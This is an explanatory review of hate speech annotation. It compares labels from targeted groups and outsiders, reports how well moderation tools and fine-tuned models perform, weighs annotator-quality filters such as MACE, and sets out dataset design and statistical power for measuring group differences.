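Suvarna and colleagues used the labels from ModelCitizens to test ten systems already in use on 669 posts, treating the targeted group's labels as correct. OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content, was right on 63.6% of the posts on average, which was also the average for the three dedicated moderation tools in the test.

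The table shows some of the results, including those for two models that Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the targeted groups' labels for the other 6,153 posts.

| System | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Black people | Posts about women | All eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 57.3% | 50.7% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 64.6% | 53.5% | 73.8% | 63.6% |
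| Llama Guard 3 | 72.9% | 63.4% | 76.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.2% | 73.8% | 67.9% |
| o4-mini | 72.9% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% | 59.2% | 72.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 71.8% | 85.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.1% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 79.2% | 69.0% | 81.3% | 74.7% |

Suvarna and colleagues published these results in July 2025. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores don't measure how well current systems perform.

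The moderation tools' 63.6% accuracy is only slightly better than that of a tool that called every post harmless, which would be right about 60% of the time because about 40% of the posts in ModelCitizens count as toxic. The majority label of three people from outside the targeted group matches that of three members on 72.5% of posts, so the tools were poorer guides to a group's views than a few outsiders would have been. A perfect score was not possible, though, because another three members would also have disagreed with the first three on some posts.

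Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points, to slightly above the outsiders' level. The improvement also held for posts with an added conversation, where the fine-tuned model scored 74.5% and the best of the others scored 65.2%. The evidence for Muslims is weaker because, judging by the percentages, only 96 test posts were about them. Gemma's rise from 78.1% to 79.2% therefore means it classified one more post correctly.

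Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a tool makes. A tool that misses attacks on Muslims and one that removes Muslims' harmless posts could have the same score.

### Do separate labels train better classifiers?

To test whether fine-tuning worked because the labels came from the targeted groups, Suvarna and colleagues trained the same Llama model on other labels for the same posts.

| Training labels | Accuracy on the targeted groups' labels |
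|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Control group | 72.3% |
| Merged | 74.9% |
| Targeted group | 75.2% |

Training on control-group labels also produced almost three-quarters of the gain. Most of what the model learned was apparently common to both groups, such as what these machine-written statements look like and what people in general count as hate speech. The gap between merged and target-group labels is about two posts in 669, which is negligible. The gap between target-group and control-group labels is 2.9 points, or about 19 posts. It is in the expected direction, but it could easily have been much smaller or larger on another test set of this size.

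The labels are consistent with the contrast with the Brexit classifiers. The two sides in ModelCitizens had fairly similar thresholds, while the Muslim immigrants in the Brexit study labeled four times as many tweets hateful as the control group. Separate training labels should matter most when the groups differ that much, and merging the labels loses little when the groups' disagreements run in both directions.

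Other researchers have kept every annotator's label instead of making one set of labels per group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The first model learned from majority labels and the second from the share of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators and averaged the layers' predictions.

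| | Majority labels | Shares of votes | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what the majority vote discards, so dataset makers have to change how they collect labels. Their test doesn't fully support this conclusion because they scored all three models against the majority label, which on a disputed post might have been different with another three annotators. A model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would score worse for it. Averaging the 106 output layers also merges the annotators again at the final step, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in confidence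 is the more useful result, since a moderator could use it to find doubtful posts. HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so none of these results show what happens to a targeted group's labels.

### Later tests on the Brexit data

Two later studies reused the Brexit tweets. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) used the offensiveness labels in *PERSEVAL*, a framework for testing models of individual annotators. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on labels from some of the six annotators and tested it on labels from the others. One version took only the tweet as input, while another also took the annotator's group (target or control).

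| F1 for "offensive" | Tweet only | Tweet and group |
|---|---|---|
| New tweets, all labels together | 0.567 | 0.558 |
| New tweets, average per annotator | 0.519 | 0.524 |
| Tweets seen with other people's labels, all labels together | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Tweets seen with other people's labels, average per annotator | 0.543 | 0.557 |

Information about an annotator's group made almost no difference to the classifiers. This is surprising because the two groups labeled so differently, but six annotators are very few people to train and test on. One unusual person, such as the control annotator who often agreed with the target group, could cancel the benefit.

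Lo and colleagues also prompted two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, without training them on the tweets. F1 rose from 0.502 to 0.527 for Llama and from 0.255 to 0.344 for Mixtral when the prompt specified which group to answer for. In every setup, the models' answers were closer to the Muslim immigrants' labels than to the control group's. This suggests that a model not trained on the tweets doesn't necessarily share the control group's threshold. However, a model can also come closer to the stricter group just by calling many tweets offensive.

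Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on the hate speech labels in *Seeing All Sides*. Asking the models to consider the perspectives of Muslim immigrants and of people from other backgrounds worked better than asking a plain question. The models came closest to the annotators when they gave a single yes or no and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the estimated share of annotators who would say "hateful". Asking the models to write out six separate labels, or to estimate the share directly, worked less well.

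The best of these models had a cross-entropy of 0.35 without examples. Cross-entropy measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, and lower is better. The best system in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition reached 0.235 on the same dataset three years earlier. Both scores are based on soft labels, which don't record who cast each vote.

### Three flagging rules applied to 1,000 posts

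Akhtar and colleagues suggest two ways to use group-trained classifiers. A platform could rely on the target-trained classifier to "give voice" to the people under attack, or it could use the either-group rule to include both perspectives. On the Brexit tweets, the two options gave nearly identical results because the control-trained classifier flagged so few of them.

They differed more in the earlier paper, where Akhtar and colleagues had no background information on the annotators and divided them by how they had labeled the tweets. On a dataset of sexist tweets, the better of the two group classifiers caught 90.7% of the sexist tweets, and 72.0% of the tweets it flagged were sexist. The either-group rule caught 93.9%, and 66.5% of the tweets it flagged were sexist. The test set had about 160 sexist tweets, so the rule caught about five more of them but also flagged about 20 more tweets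 that weren't sexist.

An invented example shows who this might harm. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about Muslims, and a large panel of Muslims would call 120 of them harmful. Of these, 60 are open attacks and 60 are coded ones, such as remarks about an invasion. Muslims wrote 100 of the 880 harmless posts, including jokes among friends and accounts of abuse they had received. The table shows how many posts of each kind the classifiers flag.

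| Posts | Number | Merged | Target-trained | Control-trained | Either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attacks | 60 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 58 |
| Coded attacks | 60 | 15 | 48 | 5 | 49 |
| Harmless, by non-Muslims | 780 | 16 | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Harmless, by Muslims | 100 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 26 |

The control-trained classifier flags more of the Muslims' harmless posts here, perhaps because outsiders mistake reclaimed slurs and in-jokes for attacks. But the target-trained classifier also flags some harmless posts. A post that quotes abuse to condemn it contains the same words as the abuse. Suvarna and colleagues cite research on the harm to victims when platforms remove their descriptions of hate crimes.

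| | Merged | Target-trained | Either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts missed | 48 | 15 | 13 |
| Harmless posts removed | 28 | 50 | 71 |
| Harmless posts by Muslims removed | 12 | 10 | 26 |
| If coded attacks count as harmless: harmful posts missed | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| If coded attacks count as harmless: harmless posts removed | 43 | 98 | 120 |

Switching from the merged classifier to the target-trained one catches 33 more harmful posts and removes 22 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a harmful post is at least two-thirds as bad as removing a harmless one. Switching from the target-trained classifier to the either-group rule catches two more harmful posts and removes 21 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a harmful post is more than ten times as bad. Muslims, the group the rule is supposed to protect, wrote 16 of those 21 harmless posts.

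The last two rows score the same classifiers by the control group's standard, under which the coded attacks are acceptable opinions. The merged classifier now looks best, since it removes less than half as many harmless posts as the target-trained one and misses the same number of harmful ones. A platform therefore has to decide whose judgment counts before it can measure which rule works better.

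Platforms could also send some posts to human moderators instead of removing everything a classifier flags. Fleisig and colleagues suggest doing this when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. That would protect some harmless posts but could take a lot of work. In the Brexit test, the two group-trained classifiers disagreed on 40 of the 168 tweets, so moderators would have had to read almost a quarter of them.

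## Who counts as a reliable annotator

Sending disputed posts to human moderators only helps if the moderators are reliable, and "reliable" can mean several things. A consistent annotator gives the same post the same label on another day. An accurate annotator gives labels that are correct by some standard. An authoritative annotator's judgment helps set that standard.

A person can have one of these qualities without the others. Someone who calls every post harmless is consistent, even when the label is wrong. A moderator can apply a platform's rules accurately without having had any say in them. A tired Muslim annotator can mislabel a post about Muslims and still be one of the people whose considered view should count.

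Common quality checks mix the three together. They score annotators by their agreement with the majority, so the largest group on the project sets the standard, usually without anyone deciding that it should.

### The only annotator who sees the coded posts

Suppose five people label 100 posts about Muslims, and Salma is the only Muslim among them. Twenty posts are open attacks, which all five call hateful. Sixty are harmless, and all five say so. The other 20 attack Muslims in coded language that only Salma recognizes, so she calls them hateful and the other four don't.

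The project drops any annotator who agrees with the majority on fewer than 85% of posts. Salma agrees on 80%, so it drops her. The table compares her with the other four annotators and two imaginary bad ones.

| Annotator | Agrees with the majority | Correct, if the coded posts are hateful | Open attacks caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salma | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| Each of the other four | 100% | 80% | 20 |
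| Always clicks "not hateful" | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Reads like the other four but slips on a fifth of posts | about 80% | about 68% | about 16 |

The filter can't distinguish Salma from someone who never reads the posts. If only ten posts were open attacks and 70 were harmless, the person who always clicks "not hateful" would score 90% and pass, while Salma would still fail. Removing her also raises Fleiss' kappa from 0.78 to 1, which makes the dataset look better.

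Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace this mistake to two meanings of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from it is biased in the statistical sense. That doesn't make the annotator prejudiced, and the average itself may reflect prejudice. They cite research in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

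A check that doesn't compare annotators with the majority would work better here. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend using control posts so clear that no reasonable person would disagree on the label. Salma would pass this test on the open attacks, while the person who always clicks "not hateful" would fail it.

### What MACE and Dawid-Skene make of her labels

More sophisticated methods estimate how far to trust each annotator and weight their labels accordingly. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) describe the problem as circular, because researchers need the correct labels to know whom to trust and can't find those labels without already knowing whom to trust.

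Their model, MACE, assumes that each post has one true label. On any given post, an annotator either copies the true label or "spams", which means choosing a label without regard to the post:

P(label a, if the true label is t) = θ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

Here θ is the annotator's trustworthiness, and ξ(a) is how often the annotator picks label a when spamming. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed labels most probable.

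For the 500 labels in the example, the best fit gives Salma a θ of 0.75 and the other four annotators a θ of 1. In this fit, Salma spams on a quarter of the posts and always picks "hateful" when she does. Salma could instead be right, with the other four all missing the same 20 posts. Under the model, this is less probable by a factor of more than 10^28, because the model assumes that each annotator's lapses are independent of the others'. But if none of the four knows the code, they would all miss the same posts for the same reason.

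The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates. It would estimate that Salma catches every hateful post but wrongly labels a quarter of the harmless ones as hateful. That is less harsh than calling her a spammer, but the merged labels are the same.

MACE doesn't remove anyone, and Hovy and colleagues criticize filters that do, because dropping the person who agrees least always raises agreement, leaving no natural stopping point until one annotator remains. But they also suggest using trust scores to decide whom to invite back and whom to block. *Not all Fake News is Written* (2023), which is about misleading video headlines, describes a project that invited back annotators with a MACE score of at least 0.6. Salma would pass that test, although the other four would still outweigh her on the coded posts. Workers who passed the project's MACE cut-off agreed more about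 labels than those who passed a simpler accuracy test (an alpha of 0.68 against 0.57), but less about the reasons for them (0.21 against 0.33).

Hovy and colleagues had good evidence that MACE worked on the tasks they tested, such as choosing the meaning of a word. Its trust scores correlated at about 0.9 with annotators' real accuracy. But experts had already settled the answers to those tasks, so the results don't show that MACE works when annotators disagree about the right answer.

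### Filters and real spammers

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and two other filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers by other quality checks. In one, 123 people rated chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work, and 40 of them were spammers.

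The filters often removed annotators who simply disagreed. On the survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On the chatbot data, MACE and a filter based on kappa helped slightly when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators.

Most of the spammers labeled much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random, and someone who always picks the most common answer often agrees with the majority. These results show how filters treat dissent in general, but not how often they remove members of a group that the posts attack.

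Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed MACE so that each group of annotators can have its own true label. They simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE got more of the minority's true labels wrong as the groups disagreed about more items. NUTMEG recovered most of these labels. Its estimates of annotators' trustworthiness correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

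The simulation suited NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared the same opinion, unlike members of real targeted groups. On real offensiveness labels, NUTMEG made no significant difference to the classifiers that Ivey and colleagues trained. It also needs enough labels from the minority. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy, but at 10% even 15 labels were too few. NUTMEG would count Salma's labels as the Muslim view, but if a lone Muslim annotator clicked at random, it would have little evidence that those labels were unreliable.

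Quality control can also change how annotators label before it removes any of them. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine American crowdworkers who label hate speech. One called being subjective "a big no-no", because some employers refuse to pay for it. Another had enough standing on the platform to follow personal judgment. If Salma needs the money, she may learn to label the coded posts "not hateful", which would raise her agreement score but make her labels less useful.

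### Labeling more posts hateful and detecting hate better

Salma's extra labels show greater skill only because the coded posts in the example are stipulated to be hateful. With real posts, researchers see only that one annotator chooses "hateful" more often. Cercas Curry and colleagues write that a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues found white annotators "far less competent" than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite the same study for a weaker claim, that perceptions of racism vary with the annotator's race. To show that one group is more competent, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from either group's labels.

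Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 109 crowdworkers to label tweets for hate speech against women, and had expert labels as a standard, though a debatable one. Two of the researchers had already labeled the tweets, and a third, an expert on discrimination law, had settled their disagreements. The expert labels marked 50 of the 140 tweets as hateful. The first two columns below are the published averages from the first round of labeling. The last two are calculated from those averages, assuming each group of workers saw the same mix of tweets.

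| Workers | Tweets called hateful | Agreement with experts | Experts' hateful tweets flagged | Other tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 28.9% | 70.3% | 49% | 18% |
| Right-leaning | 41.5% | 62.6% | 56% | 34% |
| Men | 31.4% | 65.1% | 45% | 24% |
| Women | 42.4% | 63.1% | 58% | 34% |

Right-leaning workers called more tweets hateful than left-leaning workers did, but they agreed with the experts less. They flagged slightly more of the tweets that experts had labeled hateful and almost twice as many of the others. Women also flagged more of both kinds than men. The gap between women and men was slightly larger, in percentage points, for hateful tweets than for the others. But most tweets weren't hateful, so women's overall agreement with the experts was no higher than men's, and the difference was not significant.

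People can also flag posts for reasons that have little to do with recognizing hate. Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, labeled more tweets hateful and agreed less often with the experts.

### Three Black annotators out of 24

Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime*, reasoned in the reverse direction, inferring from a classifier's behavior that some annotators miss too much. They studied 5,672 Spanish-language tweets that 24 volunteers, three of them Black, had labeled as racist or not. Over half the tweets had only one label. Where labels overlapped, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa was about 0.01). One volunteer even gave contradictory labels to the same message, which was about the killing of a young servant in Pakistan and ended with a sarcastic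 welcome to Europe.

The classifiers tended to do best when the researchers counted borderline tweets as racist. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were too permissive, perhaps because so few were Black, and that counting the borderline tweets compensated for this. They say they can't confirm this explanation without more annotators and more information about them.

Their evidence is weak. They scored the classifiers on how well they predicted labels from the same project, so a higher score doesn't show that a classifier is better at detecting racism. The best classifier also beat the baseline by only two points, 0.868 against 0.848, and half of each score came from a test set of just 59 messages.

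One of the researchers' own examples also counts against permissiveness. The dataset labels a plain news item about the arrest of 12 Moroccan stowaways "racist", although Perspective API gave it a toxicity of only 14%. The number of Black annotators may also be the wrong number to look at here. For tweets about Moroccans, the relevant number is how many volunteers were Moroccan, and the researchers knew only the volunteers' race.

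### Evidence from outside the labels

Researchers could look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's label, such as the author's intent. If the people who wrote Salma's 20 coded posts also post open attacks on Muslims, she is more likely to be right about them. An author's history can be a poor guide, though. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, trained a classifier on the terms most typical of each author's earlier tweets. It predicted activists' labels worse than a program that always answered "neither racist nor sexist". A list of typical words is a crude summary of what someone believes, so a person reading the old posts might do better. A post can also spread a stereotype even if its author meant well.

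Knowledge of coded terms is easier to test. Researchers could collect terms whose meaning is clear from how hostile communities use them, then ask annotators to explain those terms before labeling. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite a 2019 study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgments than annotators who didn't. If Salma can explain the terms and her colleagues can't, her extra labels probably reflect knowledge.

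To make this clearer, the researchers could explain the code to the other four and ask them to label the posts again. If they switch to "hateful", they lacked information the first time. If they understand the code and still say "not hateful", the disagreement is about where hate begins, which a vocabulary test can't resolve.

Muhumuza and colleagues found signs of this second kind of disagreement in HateXplain, where annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. When one annotator called a post hateful and another called it merely offensive, their highlights overlapped about as much as those of annotators who chose the same label (an average of 0.59 versus 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of the disagreement. But every annotator found these posts at least offensive, so they provide little evidence about attacks that most readers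 don't notice.

A third kind of evidence is measured harm, such as whether members of the group post less or leave a forum after reading certain messages. It should come from people who didn't label the posts, or it will only repeat their labels. It also measures something different from the other kinds of evidence, since a clumsy remark can drive people away without hostile intent, and a hateful post that nobody reads harms no one directly. Researchers therefore have to decide what "hateful" means before they can choose the evidence.

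### The targeted group's judgment as the standard

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein give two reasons for deferring to members of the targeted group. A post affects them most, and they usually have the most relevant experience of the harm. Being most affected is a reason to give them authority even if outsiders read the posts equally well. The claim that their experience makes their labels more accurate needs evidence.

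Standpoint epistemology, from feminist philosophy, supports the second reason. People who face a prejudice have to learn how it works, while those it doesn't affect can overlook it. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite the philosopher Sandra Harding for the claim that annotators are competent largely within their own lived experience, whatever their training. Other standpoint theorists claim less. Nancy Hartsock described a standpoint as something people achieve, and Alison Wylie rejected the idea that oppressed people automatically know more. On this view, Muslims who have thought about anti-Muslim prejudice, often with others, should recognize coded attacks better than outsiders, but being Muslim doesn't guarantee that ability. Cercas Curry and colleagues likewise say that belonging to the targeted group is "not necessarily sufficient".

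The main difficulty is that members disagree. "The group's judgment" may then be the view of most of the members a project recruited. That majority outvotes a minority within the group, just as the original majority outvoted Salma. Some members may also treat criticism of a religious doctrine as hatred of believers.

Disagreement among Muslims is a reason to ask more Muslims rather than turn to non-Muslims. Cercas Curry and colleagues also separate naming a prejudice from deciding what to do about it, so a community could have the authority to call a post prejudiced without deciding whether a platform should remove it. This makes the position easier to defend, but someone else then has to decide what to remove.

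### Trained experts as the standard

Expertise could matter more than identity, because people who study or campaign against prejudice learn to recognize forms of it they have never faced. Waseem had feminist and antiracist activists label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The activists could skip a tweet if they weren't confident. Crowdworkers then labeled the same tweets without that option.

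| | Racist, sexist or both | Kappa with the activists |
|---|---|---|
| Activists | 15.2% | |
| Crowdworkers, majority label | 26.3% | 0.34 |
| Crowdworkers, unanimous labels only | 14.8% | 0.70 |

The activists, who were the experts, labeled far fewer tweets hateful than the crowdworkers' majority vote did, so labeling more posts hateful is not a sign of skill.

Waseem concludes that classifiers trained on the activists' labels perform better. With the best sets of features, they reach an F1 of 91.2 out of 100, against 83.9 for those trained on the crowdworkers' labels. But Waseem appears to have tested each classifier on labels from the group that trained it, so this shows that the activists' labels were easier to predict, not that they were right. They were easier to predict partly because fewer of them were hateful. A program that always chose "neither" would score 77.8 on the activists'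 labels and 70.8 on the crowdworkers', a gap almost as large as the one between the trained classifiers.

It is also unclear which experts to trust. Two researchers had already labeled some of the tweets for an earlier project. Agreement with their labels was very low (average kappa 0.14), and most disagreements were over tweets that only the researchers had called hateful. The comparison is limited because they had labeled only 96 of the 2,876 shared tweets as hateful. Formal credentials can also mislead. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites research in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts.

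Defenders of expertise can reply that relying on experts doesn't have to exclude the targeted group. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend involving scholars and activists at every stage, and recruiting people with lived experience when such experts aren't available. A Muslim who works for an organization that monitors anti-Muslim abuse has both expertise and lived experience.

Waseem's proposal for saving experts' time is riskier. Crowdworkers would label every post, and experts would mainly check the ones the crowdworkers disagreed about. If four non-Muslims labeled the posts in the example first, they would agree on all 100, and no expert would see the 20 coded ones.

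### A fixed definition, whoever applies it

Prescriptive guidelines base labels on a written text instead of annotators' own judgments. Anyone can read the text, object to it and check whether annotators followed it, which helps a platform explain its decisions.

Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that hate depends on shared stereotypes rather than personal offense, which is a reason to think a fixed definition is possible. Researchers can catalogue a culture's stereotypes, and annotators can then recognize a reference to one whether or not it offends them. Frequent disagreement among annotators doesn't refute this. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides, and few people would conclude from such low agreement that tumor severity is subjective.

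But a definition can't give annotators the knowledge they need to apply it. "Does this post refer to a stereotype about Muslims?" is a clear question, yet Salma's colleagues would still answer it incorrectly. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that guidelines can't make up for missing experience, and that such categories have fuzzy borders.

Guidelines can also shift every group's threshold for calling a tweet hateful. In a second round, Hettiachchi and colleagues gave the crowdworkers definitions and examples of specific types of hate speech. Women and men no longer differed significantly in how many tweets they flagged. But left-leaning workers now called 45.4% of tweets hateful, up from 28.9%, and right-leaning workers 68.1%, up from 41.5%. Agreement with the experts fell slightly for women and by about seven points for men. One possible reason is that workers now had five options for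 "hateful" and only one for "not hateful".

Supporters of fixed definitions could add a glossary of coded terms, written with members of the targeted group and updated as the codes change. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest letting annotators say when they lack the experience to label a post. Both measures would help, but they rely on the targeted group's knowledge of what the definition covers.

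### No single group as the standard

Perspectivists avoid choosing one standard in advance. Basile and colleagues point out that when a task is hard, most annotators can be wrong and the real experts can be in the minority. A dataset that keeps every label lets later users recover those experts' judgments. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) similarly argues for preserving annotators' perspectives until a classifier makes its prediction, because this gives the classifier's users more choices.

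Cercas Curry and colleagues object that perspectivism gives equal validity to every position on racism or sexism. An annotator who agrees with a racist post may call it harmless, and that label should not count as one more legitimate perspective. They want researchers to give more weight to a minority with relevant experience than to a majority without it.

A perspectivist can accept much of this, since perspectivism holds that differing labels can all be legitimate, not that every label is. A researcher who keeps everyone's labels can still decide later how to weight them, for example by giving no weight to annotators who failed the control posts, or extra weight to Muslims on posts about Muslims.

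That reply leaves open whose judgment should decide, because a platform still has to remove a post or leave it up. The Consensus Trap describes "jury learning", in which the person running a classifier chooses the make-up of a panel and the system predicts the panel's verdict. Changing the panel changed 14% of toxicity decisions. According to Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, most perspectivist papers still score their models against an averaged label, which would penalize a classifier for agreeing with Salma on the coded posts.

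## Designing datasets that can show group differences

A platform can give extra weight to Muslims' judgments only if a dataset has enough labels from Muslims and links each label to the annotator who gave it. Few datasets meet both conditions, and those that recruit annotators at random are very unlikely to.

### What random recruitment produces

Suppose 6% of the annotators on a crowdworking platform are Muslim, and three random annotators label each post. The chance that none of the three is Muslim is 0.94³ ≈ 0.83, so about 17% of posts have at least one Muslim annotator. The chance of a Muslim majority is 3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 0.01, or 1%. Paying for five annotators instead of three raises the chance of at least one Muslim annotator to 27% but lowers the chance of a Muslim majority to 0.2%.

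In matched recruitment, researchers first identify which annotators belong to the targeted group, then assign a fixed number of those members to each post. The table compares the designs for 1,000 posts.

| Annotators per post | Labels to pay for | Posts with any Muslim annotator | Posts with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,000 | 169 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 random | 5,000 | 266 | 2 |
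| 3 Muslims and 3 others | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

To get an average of three Muslim annotators per post by chance, researchers would have to buy 50 labels per post, or 50,000 in all.

One drawback of matching is that simple averages no longer describe the pool. If Muslims call 20% of posts hateful and others call 5% hateful, the average is 12.5% in the matched dataset but 5.9% in the pool, so users have to reweight the labels. Majority votes can also tie, as they did on the Brexit tweets.

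### What current datasets record

The survey of 135 datasets by Wang and colleagues shows how little most dataset makers report about their annotators.

| What the makers report | Datasets |
|---|---|
| No demographics at all | 78 |
| Age | 33 |
| Gender | 33 |
| Language | 32 |
| Education | 18 |
| Nationality or other location | 18 |
| Profession, income or similar | 10 |
| Experience of the subject, social media or online abuse | 7 |
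| Sexual orientation | 6 |
| Political leanings | 3 |

The survey's count of seven datasets on experience covers more than experience of abuse, so fewer than seven may record abuse specifically. The survey doesn't say how many datasets record religion or migration.

Majority votes in 48 datasets then remove much of the remaining evidence of group differences. Nine datasets discard disputed posts, which are the ones a study of these differences needs most. Wang and colleagues mention at most seven annotators per post, so even with perfect matching, each post would have at most three or four annotators from each of two groups.

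In *HatePRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) drew up 34 questions to ask about any hate speech dataset, including whether its makers state the annotators' religion, whether the annotators represented the targeted groups, and whether the project covered therapy for the annotators. Dataset makers could answer these questions before they start.

### Defining the group

"Muslim immigrant" combines at least three characteristics. A woman born in Leeds to Pakistani parents may be Muslim without being an immigrant, and a Polish builder who moved there is an immigrant but probably not Muslim. Researchers should therefore ask annotators separately about their religion, their ethnicity, and where they and their parents were born, and let them describe themselves. However, each extra distinction leaves fewer annotators in each group.

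Categories are cheapest to settle in a pilot. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* presents the XtremeSpeech dataset. When the researchers added "large ethnic groups" as a category for Kenya, they had annotators go back over every passage already marked "ethnic minority" or "indigenous group", at €1 per passage.

Selecting annotators for one relevant characteristic can mean overlooking another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes an Arabic sexism dataset that matched three annotators, two men and one woman, to each dialect. Every comment was labeled by people who knew its dialect, but the two men could outvote the woman on any comment about women.

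### Recruiting

Screening workers on a crowdsourcing platform is the cheapest way to find members of a group. Suvarna and colleagues used Prolific, but they covered only eight of the 13 groups in ToxiGen, chosen partly because Prolific had enough people from each. Research can therefore miss groups whose members seldom do crowdwork. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, researchers found the usual platforms impractical and trained native speakers instead.

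Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) hired four trans and nonbinary annotators at $20 an hour to label *TIDEs*, a dataset of 3,479 posts for detecting transphobia. They first met with each annotator to explain the work and check that the annotator was familiar with online transphobia.

The XtremeSpeech team interviewed local fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya and chose 13 of them for their local knowledge rather than for belonging to a targeted group. In Germany, where immigrants were the most common target, all four annotators were native speakers of German. The fact-checkers helped design the labels and collected the 20,297 passages themselves, including some from WhatsApp groups that a keyword search would not reach. The work cost about €30,000, at €1.50 per passage.

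| Dataset | Who labeled | How they handled disagreement | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| XtremeSpeech | Local fact-checkers | Discussion, and relabeling of affected categories | No |
| TIDEs | A researcher and four trans or nonbinary annotators | Consensus meetings | No |
| AfriHate | Trained native speakers | Majority vote | No |
| ModelCitizens | Crowdworkers from inside and outside each group | Separate labels for each side | Yes |

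The first three datasets draw on knowledge that ordinary crowdworkers may lack, but without a control group they can't show whether outsiders would have labeled the posts differently. Researchers should also recruit the control group the same way they recruit the in-group annotators. If they screen trans annotators for knowledge of transphobia but don't screen the controls, a difference between the two groups' labels could come from the screening rather than group membership.

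### How many annotators

The number of annotators matters more than the number of labels. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), a study of how people rate computer-written summaries, kept the number of ratings fixed and varied the number of annotators from 3 to 75. The chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when only a few people gave all the ratings.

The same thing happens with group gaps. Suppose A annotators in each group label m posts each. They call a share p of posts hateful on average, and individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. Then, roughly:

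standard error of the gap = √(2 × [s² + p(1 − p)/m] / A)

With p at 20% and s at 15 percentage points, 3,000 labels per group give these results:

| Annotators per group | Posts each | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 12.3 points |
| 15 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 60 | 50 | 2.9 points |

A real gap of ten points would be clear with 60 people per group, but with three it would be indistinguishable from random variation. Having the three people label more posts would hardly help, because the variance between people (s²) would stay the same. The drawback of the larger groups is that researchers would have to find, screen and train 57 more people for each one.

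Published power calculations also suggest that common designs are too small, although they concern comparisons between computer systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that three workers and 100 items are too few under typical assumptions. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled toxicity ratings from the survey by Kumar and colleagues to find how many they needed to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. By one measure, they needed 500 ratings when they ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when they kept each batch of comments together with its raters.

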